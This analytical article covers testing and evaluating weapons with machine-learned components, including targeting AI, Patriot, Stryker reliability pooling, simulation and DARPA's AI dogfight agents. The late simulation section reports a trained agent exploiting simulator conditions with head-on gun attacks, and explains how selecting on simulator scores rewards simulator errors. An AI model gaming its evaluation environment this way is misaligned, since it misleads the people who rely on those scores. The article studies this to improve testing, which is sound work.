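In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior U.S. Air Force intelligence official, described what looks like an extreme case. According to the original account, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, he said an experimental target-recognition program had first received data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, he said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

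The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's own confidence score, not a measured success rate. Simpson said the program was "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so the case can't establish that the angle caused the drop, although it has become a standard warning about changes of angle. The program's name, its score on the first sensor's data, the number of images and the definition of "accurate" are not public. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", whereas Defense One described a test. The case is good evidence that a large drop can happen, but with so little detail it is almost no help in estimating how often.

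The confidence scores are the more worrying part, since operators may rely on them when they have no other way to judge an output. A model is calibrated if, for example, the outputs it scores at 90 per cent are right about 90 per cent of the time. Developers often correct overconfidence by dividing the model's raw scores by a single constant. They choose the constant using data they kept back from training, so it suits the conditions in that data. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) compared models on wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue samples. It found that calibration often got worse when the conditions changed, so the scores tend to become less trustworthy at about the same time as the outputs.

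### The Patriot in Iraq

Software without any learned component can fail in the same way. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. One aircraft was American and the other British, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Engineers had written Patriot's logic as rules, so training data could not have been the cause.

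The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated Patriot's performance and published a short summary of a classified report. It judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But the system also misclassified two friendly aircraft, one as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile homing in on radar.

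The board found that Patriot's operating rules, displays and software did not suit the war in Iraq. The system worked largely automatically, and the army had trained its crews to trust the software. That approach makes sense under heavy missile attack, when crews have little time and most of what is approaching is hostile. In Iraq, nine missiles arrived over 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

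Patriot wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one for every 20,500. In the war its designers had in mind, with perhaps ten enemy missiles for each friendly sortie, the same error rate would have meant one friendly aircraft shot down for every 205,000 missiles, and probably nobody would have noticed the fault. In Iraq, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft for nine enemy missiles. The weapon could therefore have become unacceptable without any change in its error rate per aircraft.

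The mismatch was only part of the explanation. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and batteries received little information from other radars. The board also said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. It recommended more operator control and changes to the software and displays.

### Measuring what the tests cover

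Neither the Patriot's designers nor Simpson's programmers needed statistics to find the gap. They needed a list of the conditions of use to compare with the conditions of test. Combinatorial coverage is a way to make this comparison systematically. Testers choose a few factors, divide each into a few values, and count how many combinations of values appear in their data:

coverage = combinations that appear in the tests / combinations that are possible

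Suppose the factors are weather (clear, haze or rain), light (day, dusk or night), background (desert, forest or snow) and viewing angle (oblique or vertical). There are 54 combinations of all four factors, but only 45 pairs of values, such as "haze at night" or "snow from above". Each scene contains six pairs, and nine well-chosen scenes can cover all 45. The five seeker flights that produced 10,000 frames would cover only six pairs, or 13 per cent, if every flight took place on a clear day over desert at the same angle.

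Testers of conventional software count pairs because experience has shown that a small number of factors acting together cause nearly all failures. For learned components, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use a version that compares two sets of data directly. It is the share of combinations in one set that are missing from the other:

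missing share = combinations in use but not in the tests / combinations in use

They tested the idea by training a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and then showing it digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. Their four factors were the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and which of 25 regions the image falls into when a second network compresses it to two numbers. They then separated the rotated images whose pairs of factor values had all occurred in the upright images from those with at least one new pair.

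| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs missing from the upright images | Accuracy on images with no new pair | Accuracy on images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on images with a new pair. Coverage therefore helps to pick out hard cases, but it is poor evidence that a component is safe to use. The share of missing pairs stayed between 5 and 10 per cent while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 per cent, and at 90 degrees the network was wrong about roughly four-fifths of the images that counted as covered. Cody and colleagues found a measure that rose steadily as accuracy fell, but it reversed the comparison, counting pairs in the upright images that were missing from the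 rotated ones.

Even that relationship disappeared when they left out the factor based on the second network, because the loop and darkness factors hardly change when a digit is rotated. They present their results as a rebuttal of critics who had found no link between coverage and error, but the rebuttal holds only if one of the factors registers the shift. A tester who had listed weather, light and background but not viewing angle would have seen nothing wrong with the program that Simpson described.

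Wiesbrock raises a different objection, that coverage doesn't account for how often conditions occur. A set of nine scenes that covers every pair gives snow at night about as much weight as desert by day, so the success rate on those scenes doesn't estimate performance in any particular setting. But coverage and weighting can be combined. A list of uncovered combinations shows testers where w is undefined, and an estimate of how often each one occurs shows which are worth a live shot.

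### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Some developers instead use a detector during operation to flag inputs unlike the training data. The usual detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest version uses the model's confidence as the score and flags inputs on which it is low. Others use the model's raw scores before the software rescales them to add up to one, or combine the scores of all possible labels. ODIN slightly alters an image before measuring confidence, because the change tends to affect confidence differently for unfamiliar images.

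Judging by Simpson's program, the simplest detector, a threshold on confidence, may work poorly. If the program's confidence was about 90 per cent on images that it mostly got wrong, a threshold of, say, 70 per cent would probably have let most of those images through.

Researchers usually grade detectors by the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Guessing earns a grade of 0.5 and perfect detection earns 1. Corso and colleagues compared four detectors in this way and found that their grades were only partly correlated, so a model that suits one detector may not suit another. For the wildlife recogniser, they used satellite images, pictures of tissue and cells, and random noise as unfamiliar inputs, all of which look very different from photographs of animals. The shifts that matter most to an armed force can be much subtler,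 such as a tank seen from a new angle, so a high grade on this test is weak evidence that a detector would catch them. Testers also can't collect examples of inputs that nobody has thought of.

Even a fairly good detector makes a weapon hold fire in many engagements that would have succeeded. Suppose the detector flags 80 per cent of hazy images and 5 per cent of clear ones, and the weapon holds fire whenever an image is flagged. In the war with 60 per cent haze, the weapon without a detector acts in every engagement and is right in 68 per cent of them. With the detector, it acts in only half of all engagements and is right in 84 per cent of those, so it succeeds in 42 per cent of the total. That trade-off is good if the main worry is an attack on an ambulance, but bad for an interceptor with one chance at a warhead.

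### An enemy does not sample at random

The weather doesn't care which weapon is in use, so testers can estimate how often haze will occur and reweight their results. An enemy looks for whatever makes the weapon fail and then does it as often as possible. The failure rate to expect is then closer to the worst one the enemy can bring about than to any average:

F_enemy = max fᵢ, over the conditions the enemy can create

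In the desert example, an enemy with enough smoke generators can hold the recogniser to 50 per cent. Suppose also that vehicles under nets made up 1 per cent of the tests and that the recogniser missed every one. Those misses would have lowered its test score by one percentage point. If the enemy put nets over every vehicle, the recogniser would miss them all. This is exactly the loss the weighting bound allows, since w is then 100.

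A confidence level doesn't account for an enemy who adapts, because it assumes random, independent draws, and the enemy's moves are neither. Once one unit discovers that a certain paint scheme defeats the system, the others will copy it, so many failures occur close together after months of good results.

Assuming the worst about every condition would be too pessimistic, because the enemy does not control the weather, may not know which recogniser it is facing, and has to pay for every camouflage net. Testers might therefore list the countermeasures that an enemy could easily afford, test each separately, and report the lowest result next to the average. Showing 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence against each of ten countermeasures would take 220 shots in total without a failure, and the enemy could still invent another countermeasure. Freeman and Wach (2023) write in *Digital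 Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems* that little is understood about how to identify the enemy actions, or changes in operating conditions, that would push a model outside its design limits.

### What retraining does to old evidence

Retraining, the usual remedy for a distribution shift, fits the model better to current conditions, but each update is formally a new system with no tests. If the army keeps the old model instead, the test record still describes the software in the weapon, but the tests were run under conditions that have since changed.

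Most engineers would find that too strict, since they have good reason to think the new version is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what such a belief is worth. Suppose the old version's failure rate is known to be p, and an assessor is confident to degree c that the new version is no worse. The worst case for the expected failure rate of the new version is

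1 − c × (1 − p)

The assessor believes with probability c that the new version fails no more often than the old one, and allows that it might otherwise fail every time. If the old version failed 5 per cent of the time and c is 90 per cent, the worst-case probability of failure is 14.5 per cent. If the old version failed only once in 1,000 demands, the worst case is still about 10 per cent, almost all of it from the assessor's doubt. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can still claim only the old failure rate.

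Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to start from beliefs about the old version and update them with a few tests of the new one, even if the new version is certain to be better. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be good, failing once in 1,000 demands, or dreadful, failing half the time. Twenty successes in a row would practically rule out the dreadful case and leave an expected failure rate of 0.1 per cent. Now suppose the engineers have improved the dreadful case to a poor one, with a failure rate of 5 per cent. The remaining faults are harder to catch, because a poor system passes 20 tests in a row about 36 per cent of the time. The same 20 successes therefore leave an expected failure rate of 1.4 per cent.

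A high value of c is also hard to justify for learned components. A programmer who corrects one line of code can often argue that the rest of the program behaves as before, but retraining may change millions of parameters at once, and the usual test score may not reveal how much the model's behaviour has changed. Corso and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers retrained a large image model for a particular task, then averaged its parameters with those from before the retraining. Averaging raised accuracy on ordinary test images only from 86.2 to 87.1 per cent, but raised accuracy across five shifted sets of images from 68.6 to 77.4 per cent.

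### Which results can be carried over

Some evidence survives retraining because it was never about the learned component, and some survives if testers can supply an argument for it.

| Earlier evidence | Use after retraining | Argument it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the motor, airframe and fuse | Keep | The new model does not demand harder manoeuvres or different timing |
| Measured frequency of each condition in use | Keep | The war, and the enemy's tactics, have not changed since |
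| Stored images and flight recordings | Run them again through the new model | Developers did not use them in the retraining |
| Images that the old model got wrong | Use them to check the repair | None, but they give no failure rate |
| Hit rate of the old version | Keep at a discount | The two versions seldom differ in their results |

The discount in the last row has a simple upper limit. Let d be the probability that one version succeeds and the other fails in a random situation from the operational profile. The new version can lose at most those situations, so

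R_new ≥ R_old − d

Testers can estimate d, the share of situations in which the old and new versions differ, without firing anything, by running both on the same stored recordings. If the two never differ in 3,000 independent situations, d is below about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and the new version's hit rate is almost the same as the old one's. If they differ in 4 per cent of situations, the new hit rate could be up to about four percentage points lower or higher.

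This argument is much stronger than a general assurance that the update was minor, but it has a weakness for guidance systems. A recording contains only the images the camera captured while the old model was steering. If the new model turns slightly earlier, the camera will capture different images from then on, and the recording doesn't contain them. The stored situations also have to match the conditions of use, and the update usually gives reason to doubt that they do.

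Freeman and Wach want to formalise arguments of this kind by stating exactly in which respects a test matches the real mission and a stand-in matches the fielded system, then combining the results from each stage. Their own trial shows how much of the necessary evidence is usually missing. The ready-made image recogniser they used had an unknown test history, so they had to start testing again. They used football videos and cheap drones in place of the real mission and aircraft, and left the full experiment for later. They hypothesise that testers who can inspect the model and its training data will need fewer samples, which would give an armed force a reason to buy the rights to both.

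If a programme can afford only a few new live shots after an update, they are most useful in conditions where the old and new versions produce different outputs, or where stored recordings can't reproduce the flight. Shots chosen this way are good at finding damage from the retraining but, as with any deliberately hard tests, testers shouldn't add the results to the old hits and misses to calculate a new bound.

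## Adding simulation and prior knowledge to a few live tests

A programme that can afford only eight live shots usually has other evidence too. Engineers have tested the parts on the bench, fired earlier versions and flown the missile many times in a simulator. Each source is weaker evidence than a live shot, but ignoring them wastes information the programme has already paid for. Bayesian inference is the usual way to include this evidence. Before the live tests, testers use it to write down a probability distribution for the missile's reliability, called the prior. They then update the prior with the live results to get the posterior.

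### Five hits in eight shots

For pass-or-fail tests, the most convenient prior is a beta distribution. Its two parameters, a and b, behave like counts of successes and failures that the testers have already seen. After s hits and f misses, testers add the new counts to the old ones:

Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + s, b + f)

mean reliability = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Suppose a missile hits five times in eight shots. A tester who knows nothing else might start with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), in which every reliability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The posterior is then Beta(6, 4), which has a mean of 6/10, or 0.60. An engineer who thinks the earlier evidence is worth nine successes and one failure starts with Beta(9, 1) and ends with Beta(14, 4), which has a mean of 14/18, or 0.78.

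| Prior | Mean before the shots | Mean after | 95% interval after | Probability that reliability is at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.86 | 9% |
| Nine successes, one failure | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.93 | 45% |

Both people saw the same eight shots, so the difference between their means comes entirely from their priors. The engineer's prior has the weight of ten shots, more than the eight live ones. If the missile had hit 50 times in 80, the means would have been 0.62 and 0.66, and the choice of prior would hardly have mattered.

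Testers therefore need a way to discount evidence that is only partly relevant. The simplest is to multiply the earlier counts by a weight α between 0 and 1:

mean reliability = (5 + 9α) / (8 + 10α)

At full weight the mean is 0.78. It falls to 0.73 if α is 0.5 and to 0.68 if α is 0.2. If α is zero, the estimate is just the observed hit rate of 0.625. No formula gives the right α, so testers have to justify their choice, preferably before they see the results.

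Testers can also use the live results to decide how much to discount the earlier evidence. Suppose they start with a 50 per cent probability that the earlier evidence applies to this missile, and would use the uniform prior if it doesn't. The probability of exactly five hits in eight is 11 per cent under the uniform prior but only 5 per cent under the engineer's. The probability that the earlier evidence applies therefore drops to 32 per cent, and the combined mean is 0.66. Eight hits in eight would have raised that probability to 83 per cent.

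DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, the Pentagon's guidance for test planners, gives similar advice. It accepts earlier tests, engineering analyses and simulation as prior information, but planners should weight each by its relevance. They have to state the prior and its origin in the test plan, and check how much the conclusions change with a different prior. DOT&E also rules out priors so strong that the live results can barely change them.

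### Pooling the Stryker tests

The Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, is the best-documented military example. Its several variants share a chassis. The US Army required an average of 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures serious enough to take a vehicle out of service. In 2003 the Army drove the vehicles 192,793 miles in developmental tests, with 131 aborts, and 66,749 miles in operational tests, with 68 aborts. The operational data were split among eight variants, so the data on each were thin. Two variants had one abort each and another had none.

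The Pentagon normally analysed each variant separately, using only the operational data. In a case study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, pooled everything in a single model:

developmental test: miles to an abort ~ Weibull(ηⱼ, β)

operational test: miles to an abort ~ Weibull(δηⱼ, β)

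Here ηⱼ sets the typical distance for variant j, and β describes how the abort rate changes as mileage increases. The factor δ, shared by all variants, accounts for the difference between the two kinds of test. The model is hierarchical: the values of ηⱼ come from one common distribution, so data from the other variants help estimate ηⱼ for a variant with little data.

| Variant | Developmental test | Operational test | Miles per abort, operational data alone | Miles per abort in operational use, pooled |
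|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's vehicle | 11 aborts in 24,160 miles | 1 in 8,494 | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
| Medical evacuation | no data | 0 in 1,967 | at least 657 | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |
| Infantry carrier | 39 in 61,623 | 35 in 29,982 | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |
| Engineer squad | 35 in 25,095 | 13 in 3,771 | 290 (170 to 545) | 608 (344 to 1,043) |

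The brackets contain 95 per cent intervals. Pooling clearly helps with the commander's vehicle, because one abort is too little evidence to support an estimate of 8,494 miles per abort, especially as no vehicle of that type drove more than about 2,000 miles in the operational test. The estimate for the medical vehicle is more speculative, since it comes almost entirely from the other seven variants.

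The infantry carrier and the engineer vehicle look much better after pooling, but these gains deserve more suspicion. The carrier's estimate rises from below the 1,000-mile requirement to above it. Dickinson and colleagues estimated δ at 0.83, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.26, so on average the vehicles went somewhat less far between aborts in operational tests than in developmental ones. But the three variants with the most operational aborts, which had 60 of the 68, went only about 40 to 55 per cent as far between aborts as they had in developmental tests. A single factor for all variants fits these three poorly and pulls their estimates up. Some of the rise probably comes from the fitted Weibull model rather than from pooling. In that model the abort rate falls with distance, so a short test makes the vehicles look less reliable than a longer one would.

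Dickinson and colleagues concluded that their estimates were more accurate as well as more precise. The narrower intervals show the gain in precision, but accuracy is harder to establish because the true values are unknown. They also warned that no single model suits every case and that the analysis takes much more statistical skill than the usual one.

The choice of model can rule out some conclusions before the data are analysed. The second example in Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman's *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models* uses an imaginary family of four vehicles that engineers repair between three rounds of testing. The pooled analysis shows all four becoming more reliable, while the ordinary analysis shows this for only two. But the pooled model assumes that repairs never make a vehicle worse, so it could not have shown a decline. Fronczyk and colleagues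 acknowledge the assumption and say analysts need to check its influence. In *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025) later compared several models on the Stryker data and measured how each assumption affected the results. They favoured pooling, but only with assumptions that analysts can defend.

For the Stryker, the defence was that the variants share a chassis and that the Army made no major changes between the two phases. A missile's motor and airframe may meet the same conditions, but its learned component often won't, because developers retrain it between phases. Contractor, developmental and operational tests also differ in their objectives, in who runs them and in how realistic they are, as *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and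 colleagues, 2024) points out. A model can include a factor like δ for each difference, but estimating that factor takes data from both sides of the difference, and eight live shots are seldom enough.

### Assuming only what can be defended

A beta prior specifies far more detail than most engineers know. An engineer may have good grounds for being 80 per cent sure that a missile fails at most 2 per cent of the time, but is unlikely to know how much of that 80 per cent to assign to failure rates near 0.1 per cent and how much to rates near 2 per cent. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and others developed, doesn't require engineers to invent this detail. The assessor states a few facts about the prior, considers every distribution that fits them, and reports the least favourable posterior.

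Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a theorem for an assessor who states two facts. With probability θ, the system meets an engineering goal, a failure rate no higher than ε. And no real system of this kind can have a failure rate below some small floor. If the system then passes n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that its failure rate is below a less demanding limit p is at least

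θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst prior puts all its weight on two points, chosen to make good and bad systems as hard to tell apart as the stated facts allow. Good systems are placed exactly at ε, where they are most likely to fail a test despite meeting the goal, and bad systems just above p, where they are most likely to pass every test despite breaking the limit.

Zhao and colleagues apply the theorem to self-driving cars, whose core software is learned. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose that, before testing, an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a car is a hundred times safer than that. The car must then drive 69 million miles without a fatal accident for the assessor to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is only 10 per cent sure before testing,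 the car must drive 476 million miles. The ordinary failure-free rule, which uses no prior, requires 275 million.

The same formula works at the scale of missile tests. For example, the goal might be a failure rate of 2 per cent, and the claim 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. Without a prior, supporting that claim requires 22 failure-free shots.

| Prior confidence that the missile meets the 2% goal | Failure-free shots needed |
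|---|---|
| 20% | 43 |
| 50% | 26 |
| 80% | 10 |

Solid evidence from elsewhere can therefore reduce the number of shots needed by more than half, but weak evidence doesn't reduce it at all. The assessor can never claim a failure rate below 2 per cent with this method, however many shots succeed, because the stated facts don't distinguish between missiles that meet the goal.

A single miss sharply raises the number of shots needed. Suppose the assessor is 80 per cent sure that the missile meets the goal and has set the floor at a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. With one miss in the series, the claim takes 39 shots in total instead of 10. The ordinary rule requires 38, so the prior no longer saves any shots. The worst case now puts the good missile at the floor, because a missile that almost never fails is least likely to have produced a miss. Lowering the floor to 0.1 per cent raises the total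 to 53 shots.

### Where the prior for a learned component comes from

The conclusion depends on θ, the prior confidence that the system meets its reliability goal, and θ is harder to justify for learned software. For a simple program that shuts down a reactor, an assessor can argue from proofs and careful development that it may contain no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats driving software differently, arguing that machine learning cannot be expected to be fault-free in such a complex task.

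Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing most of the confidence in a car's safety from parts that don't use machine learning, such as a separate safety system. If that system only has to stop the car, it may need no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by ordinary methods. The equivalent for a missile might be a simple program that aborts an attack. Such a program would support high confidence that the missile avoids certain kinds of harm, but hardly any confidence that it finds its target.

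Dong and colleagues look for evidence inside the learned component. They divide its possible inputs into small regions and estimate two things for each region, the chance that an input in use will fall there and the share of the region that the component misclassifies. Its overall error rate is then

Σ (chance of an input falling in region i) × (share of region i misclassified)

They tested the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle, and present the result as a source of the prior knowledge that Zhao's group did not specify how to obtain. The approach is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but it needs a good estimate of the operational profile, and estimating that for a future war is mostly guesswork.

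The method can also require many more test miles when developers replace the software. Suppose a car with the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed with no earlier record. This paradox arises because the assessor is very confident that the old version met its goal, but has only the comparison with it as a basis for judging the new one.

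A recogniser can err in two ways, by missing a tank or by mistaking an ambulance for one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to classifiers with two such types of error. If the assessor has set a floor only for the total error rate and sees one error of a known type, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero and no number of later successes can restore it.

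Suppose the recogniser has mistaken one ambulance for a tank. The assessor's stated assumptions allow that a good recogniser might make practically no errors except missed tanks. Such a recogniser would almost never have mistaken the ambulance, whereas a bad one easily could have, so in the worst case this one error is enough to conclude that the recogniser is bad. If the log records only "one error", without its type, a good recogniser could have produced it by missing a tank, and the assessor's confidence can recover. The less detailed log therefore supports the more favourable conclusion, which a cautious assessor should not want. To avoid this without discarding information, the assessor has to justify a separate floor for each type of error.

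### Building a simulator and checking it

DOT&E counts simulation as prior information, and simulation is by far the largest source of such information for many programmes. Turning a simulator's results into evidence usually takes five steps.

Engineers first build the simulator. For a missile with a learned seeker, they need equations for its flight, a model of the target and the air, and software that generates the images the camera would see. The learned component should run unchanged inside the simulator. They also check that the simulator's code matches its design, which they call verification.

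They then validate the model by comparing it with live tests. For each shot, they feed the recorded weather, target position and launch conditions into the simulator and see how closely it reproduces what happened. They compare the seeker's lock-on time, the path and the miss distance as well as the final hit or miss, because a model can get the right result for the wrong reason. Some of these shots must be ones that nobody used to tune the model. Otherwise, the comparison has the same weakness as testing a recogniser on its training images.

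Next, the official responsible for the decision accredits the simulator, which means formally accepting it for a stated use. Validation shots can support a use such as "estimating when this seeker locks on to a stationary truck, in clear air, at two to eight kilometres". That accreditation doesn't extend to a truck under a camouflage net, even if the software can render one.

Only then do testers run large numbers of cases, choosing conditions according to the operational profile or searching automatically for failures. Finally, they correct the simulated result for the differences they found in the live tests:

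estimated reliability = S + (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)

Here S is the average hit rate in the simulator, yᵢ is 1 if live shot i hit and 0 if it missed, and sᵢ is the simulated chance of a hit under that shot's conditions. The sum measures the difference between live and simulated results.

### A million runs and eight shots

Suppose the simulator predicts a hit rate of 90 per cent in every condition, and the missile hits five times in eight live shots. The average gap is 0.625 − 0.90, or −0.275. Adding it to 0.90 gives a corrected estimate of 0.625, which is just the hit rate in the live tests.

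More runs don't help. The table shows the standard error of the corrected estimate in percentage points, assuming that 62.5 per cent of the live shots hit.

| Simulated runs | 8 live shots | 32 live shots | 100 live shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.4 | 9.1 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 17.1 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.1 | 8.6 | 4.8 |

A million runs determine very precisely what the simulator predicts, but only live shots can test whether the prediction is right. With eight live shots, going from a hundred runs to a million improves the estimate by less than half a percentage point, while adding 24 more live shots halves the error.

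A team that forgets this can easily build the kind of prior that DOT&E forbids. If it counts a million simulated runs, with 900,000 hits and 100,000 misses, as real shots, eight live misses in a row would lower its mean reliability estimate only from 90 per cent to 89.9993 per cent.

To give the simulator a fair weight, testers can ask how far its predictions tend to be from reality. If it predicts a hit rate m and testers think the gap has a standard deviation σ, the prediction is worth about

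m(1 − m) / σ² − 1

live shots. For a prediction of 90 per cent and a σ of nine percentage points, that comes to ten shots, the same as the engineer's nine successes and one failure. A σ of five points makes the simulator worth 35 shots, and a σ of two points makes it worth 224. The number of simulated runs doesn't appear in the formula, provided there are enough of them. A credible value of σ has to come from comparisons of similar simulators with live tests of similar weapons.

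A simulator can earn a larger role by predicting which live shots will go well, instead of predicting the same rate for all of them. Let r be the correlation, from shot to shot, between a simulated quantity such as miss distance and the measured one. If testers make the best use of the simulator to estimate the average miss distance, n live shots are worth

n / (1 − r²)

shots without it. With r at 0.5, eight shots are worth about 11. With r at 0.8 they are worth 22, and at 0.9 they are worth 42. This is a real gain, and it explains why the Missile Defense Agency values the thousands of measurements from each flight. But testers have to estimate r from the same eight shots. If they find 0.8, the 95 per cent interval for the true value runs from about 0.2 to 0.96, so the eight shots could be worth anything from 8 to more than 100.

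### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

AI fighter pilots trained by machine learning have publicly moved from simulation to real aircraft. In August 2020 DARPA held a contest in which AI agents fought simulated dogfights. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning: they flew enormous numbers of simulated fights, and developers adjusted them to favour whatever had scored well. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. It had perfect information about its opponent's position, and it often attacked head-on with the gun, which pilots avoid in training because they might collide.

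DARPA then moved the work to the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. Agents first flew it in December 2022. After the first flights, DARPA's programme manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results, which he had expected. DARPA did not publish the size of those differences.

By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights, including dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. According to DARPA's April 2024 account, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights. DARPA did not say who won the dogfights, but it reported that the safety pilots on board never had to take over during them.

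Even for a single unchanged system, showing 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence takes 22 flights without a serious failure, and there were only 21 flights. As is normal in developmental testing, they tested a series of systems, with an average of nearly 5,000 lines of code changed per flight. The flights are good evidence that a team can move agents from a simulator to a real fighter without losing the aircraft, but poor evidence of how often the last version would fail.

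When a safety pilot takes over, the test can't show what the agent would have done next. Salako and Muhammad discuss the same problem for a monitor that brakes a driverless car, where a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened from recorded data and a model, so part of the live test's score depends on simulation.

The July 2026 flight over Florida extended the work to one of the Air Force's six modified F-16s in the VENOM programme. According to Defense Daily's *USAF F-16 VENOM Aircraft To Enter DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements Program*, the aircraft is flying for DARPA's follow-on programme to the X-62A flights. That programme aims at combat between several aircraft beyond visual range. Part of its work is developing faster simulation models that include their own uncertainty and improve as flight data come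 in.

Several aircraft can supply flight data much faster than one, and results from different airframes would show whether a gap comes from the agent or from a particular aircraft. But the new mission makes the gap harder to measure. The result of a close dogfight depends mostly on how the two aircraft move, while beyond visual range it depends much more on radars, jamming, missiles and the enemy's decisions. A first flight over Florida can test the connection between agent and aircraft, but it provides very little evidence about these other factors.

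### Training and testing in the same simulator

The case for simulation is strong for flight. Engineers know the equations of flight and have decades of measurements from real F-16s, and they can check the simulator against thousands of moments in each new flight. An agent also has to cope with stalls, near-collisions and incoming missiles that no range officer would allow in a live trial. Without simulation, testers would have no evidence of how it handles those situations. Developers of driverless cars reached the same conclusion long ago. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

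The most serious objection applies especially to learned components. Training favours behaviour that scores well in the simulator, and errors in the simulator can raise the score as much as real skill can. Suppose developers train 100 versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 80 per cent, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the developers keep the version with the best score, that score will be about 92 or 93 per cent on average. Running that version another million times in the simulator will give the same figure, because the same error affects every run.

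Training compares far more than 100 possible behaviours, so the effect could be larger. The head-on gun attacks of 2020 are a mild example. They worked in a contest where a collision could not kill anyone, and they would have been much less attractive to anyone on board.

Developers can reduce the problem by training an agent in one simulator and testing it in another built by a separate team. An agent that exploits an error in the first simulator will probably do worse in the second. But both teams can leave out the same thing, just as programmers working separately from the same specification have made the same mistakes. Neither team is likely to model an undiscovered battery fault or a decoy the enemy has not yet shown.

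The objection is therefore weakest for the movement of the aircraft and much stronger for camera images and enemy behaviour. A programme with few live flights would do well to use them on the parts of the task where its simulators give different results, or where it has never compared them with reality. It should also set aside a few flights whose data nobody uses to improve the agent or the simulator.

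## Searching for failures, proving bounds and limiting damage

Testers can use a simulator to count successes over a million missions, but they can also have an algorithm search simulated missions for ways the system fails. For some small components, they can prove mathematically that a certain error never happens, without relying on sampling. Or they can accept that the component will sometimes fail and build safeguards around it to limit the damage.

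### A search for near-collisions

Random simulated missions reveal rare failures slowly because nearly all the missions go well. In an adaptive search, an algorithm uses the results of earlier simulated tests to choose the next one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes such a search for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS.

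The failure they looked for was a near-collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In the simulator, the algorithm controls the random part of each encounter, which is how the pilots fly when they aren't following an instruction. After each encounter it receives a score:

score = bonus for a near-collision, or minus the closest distance if there was none + Σ log(probability of each step)

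The distance term steers the search towards near misses, even before it has found a failure. The probability term favours ordinary flying over the bizarre. Without it, the results would be mostly useless, because almost any system fails if its surroundings behave strangely enough. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment.

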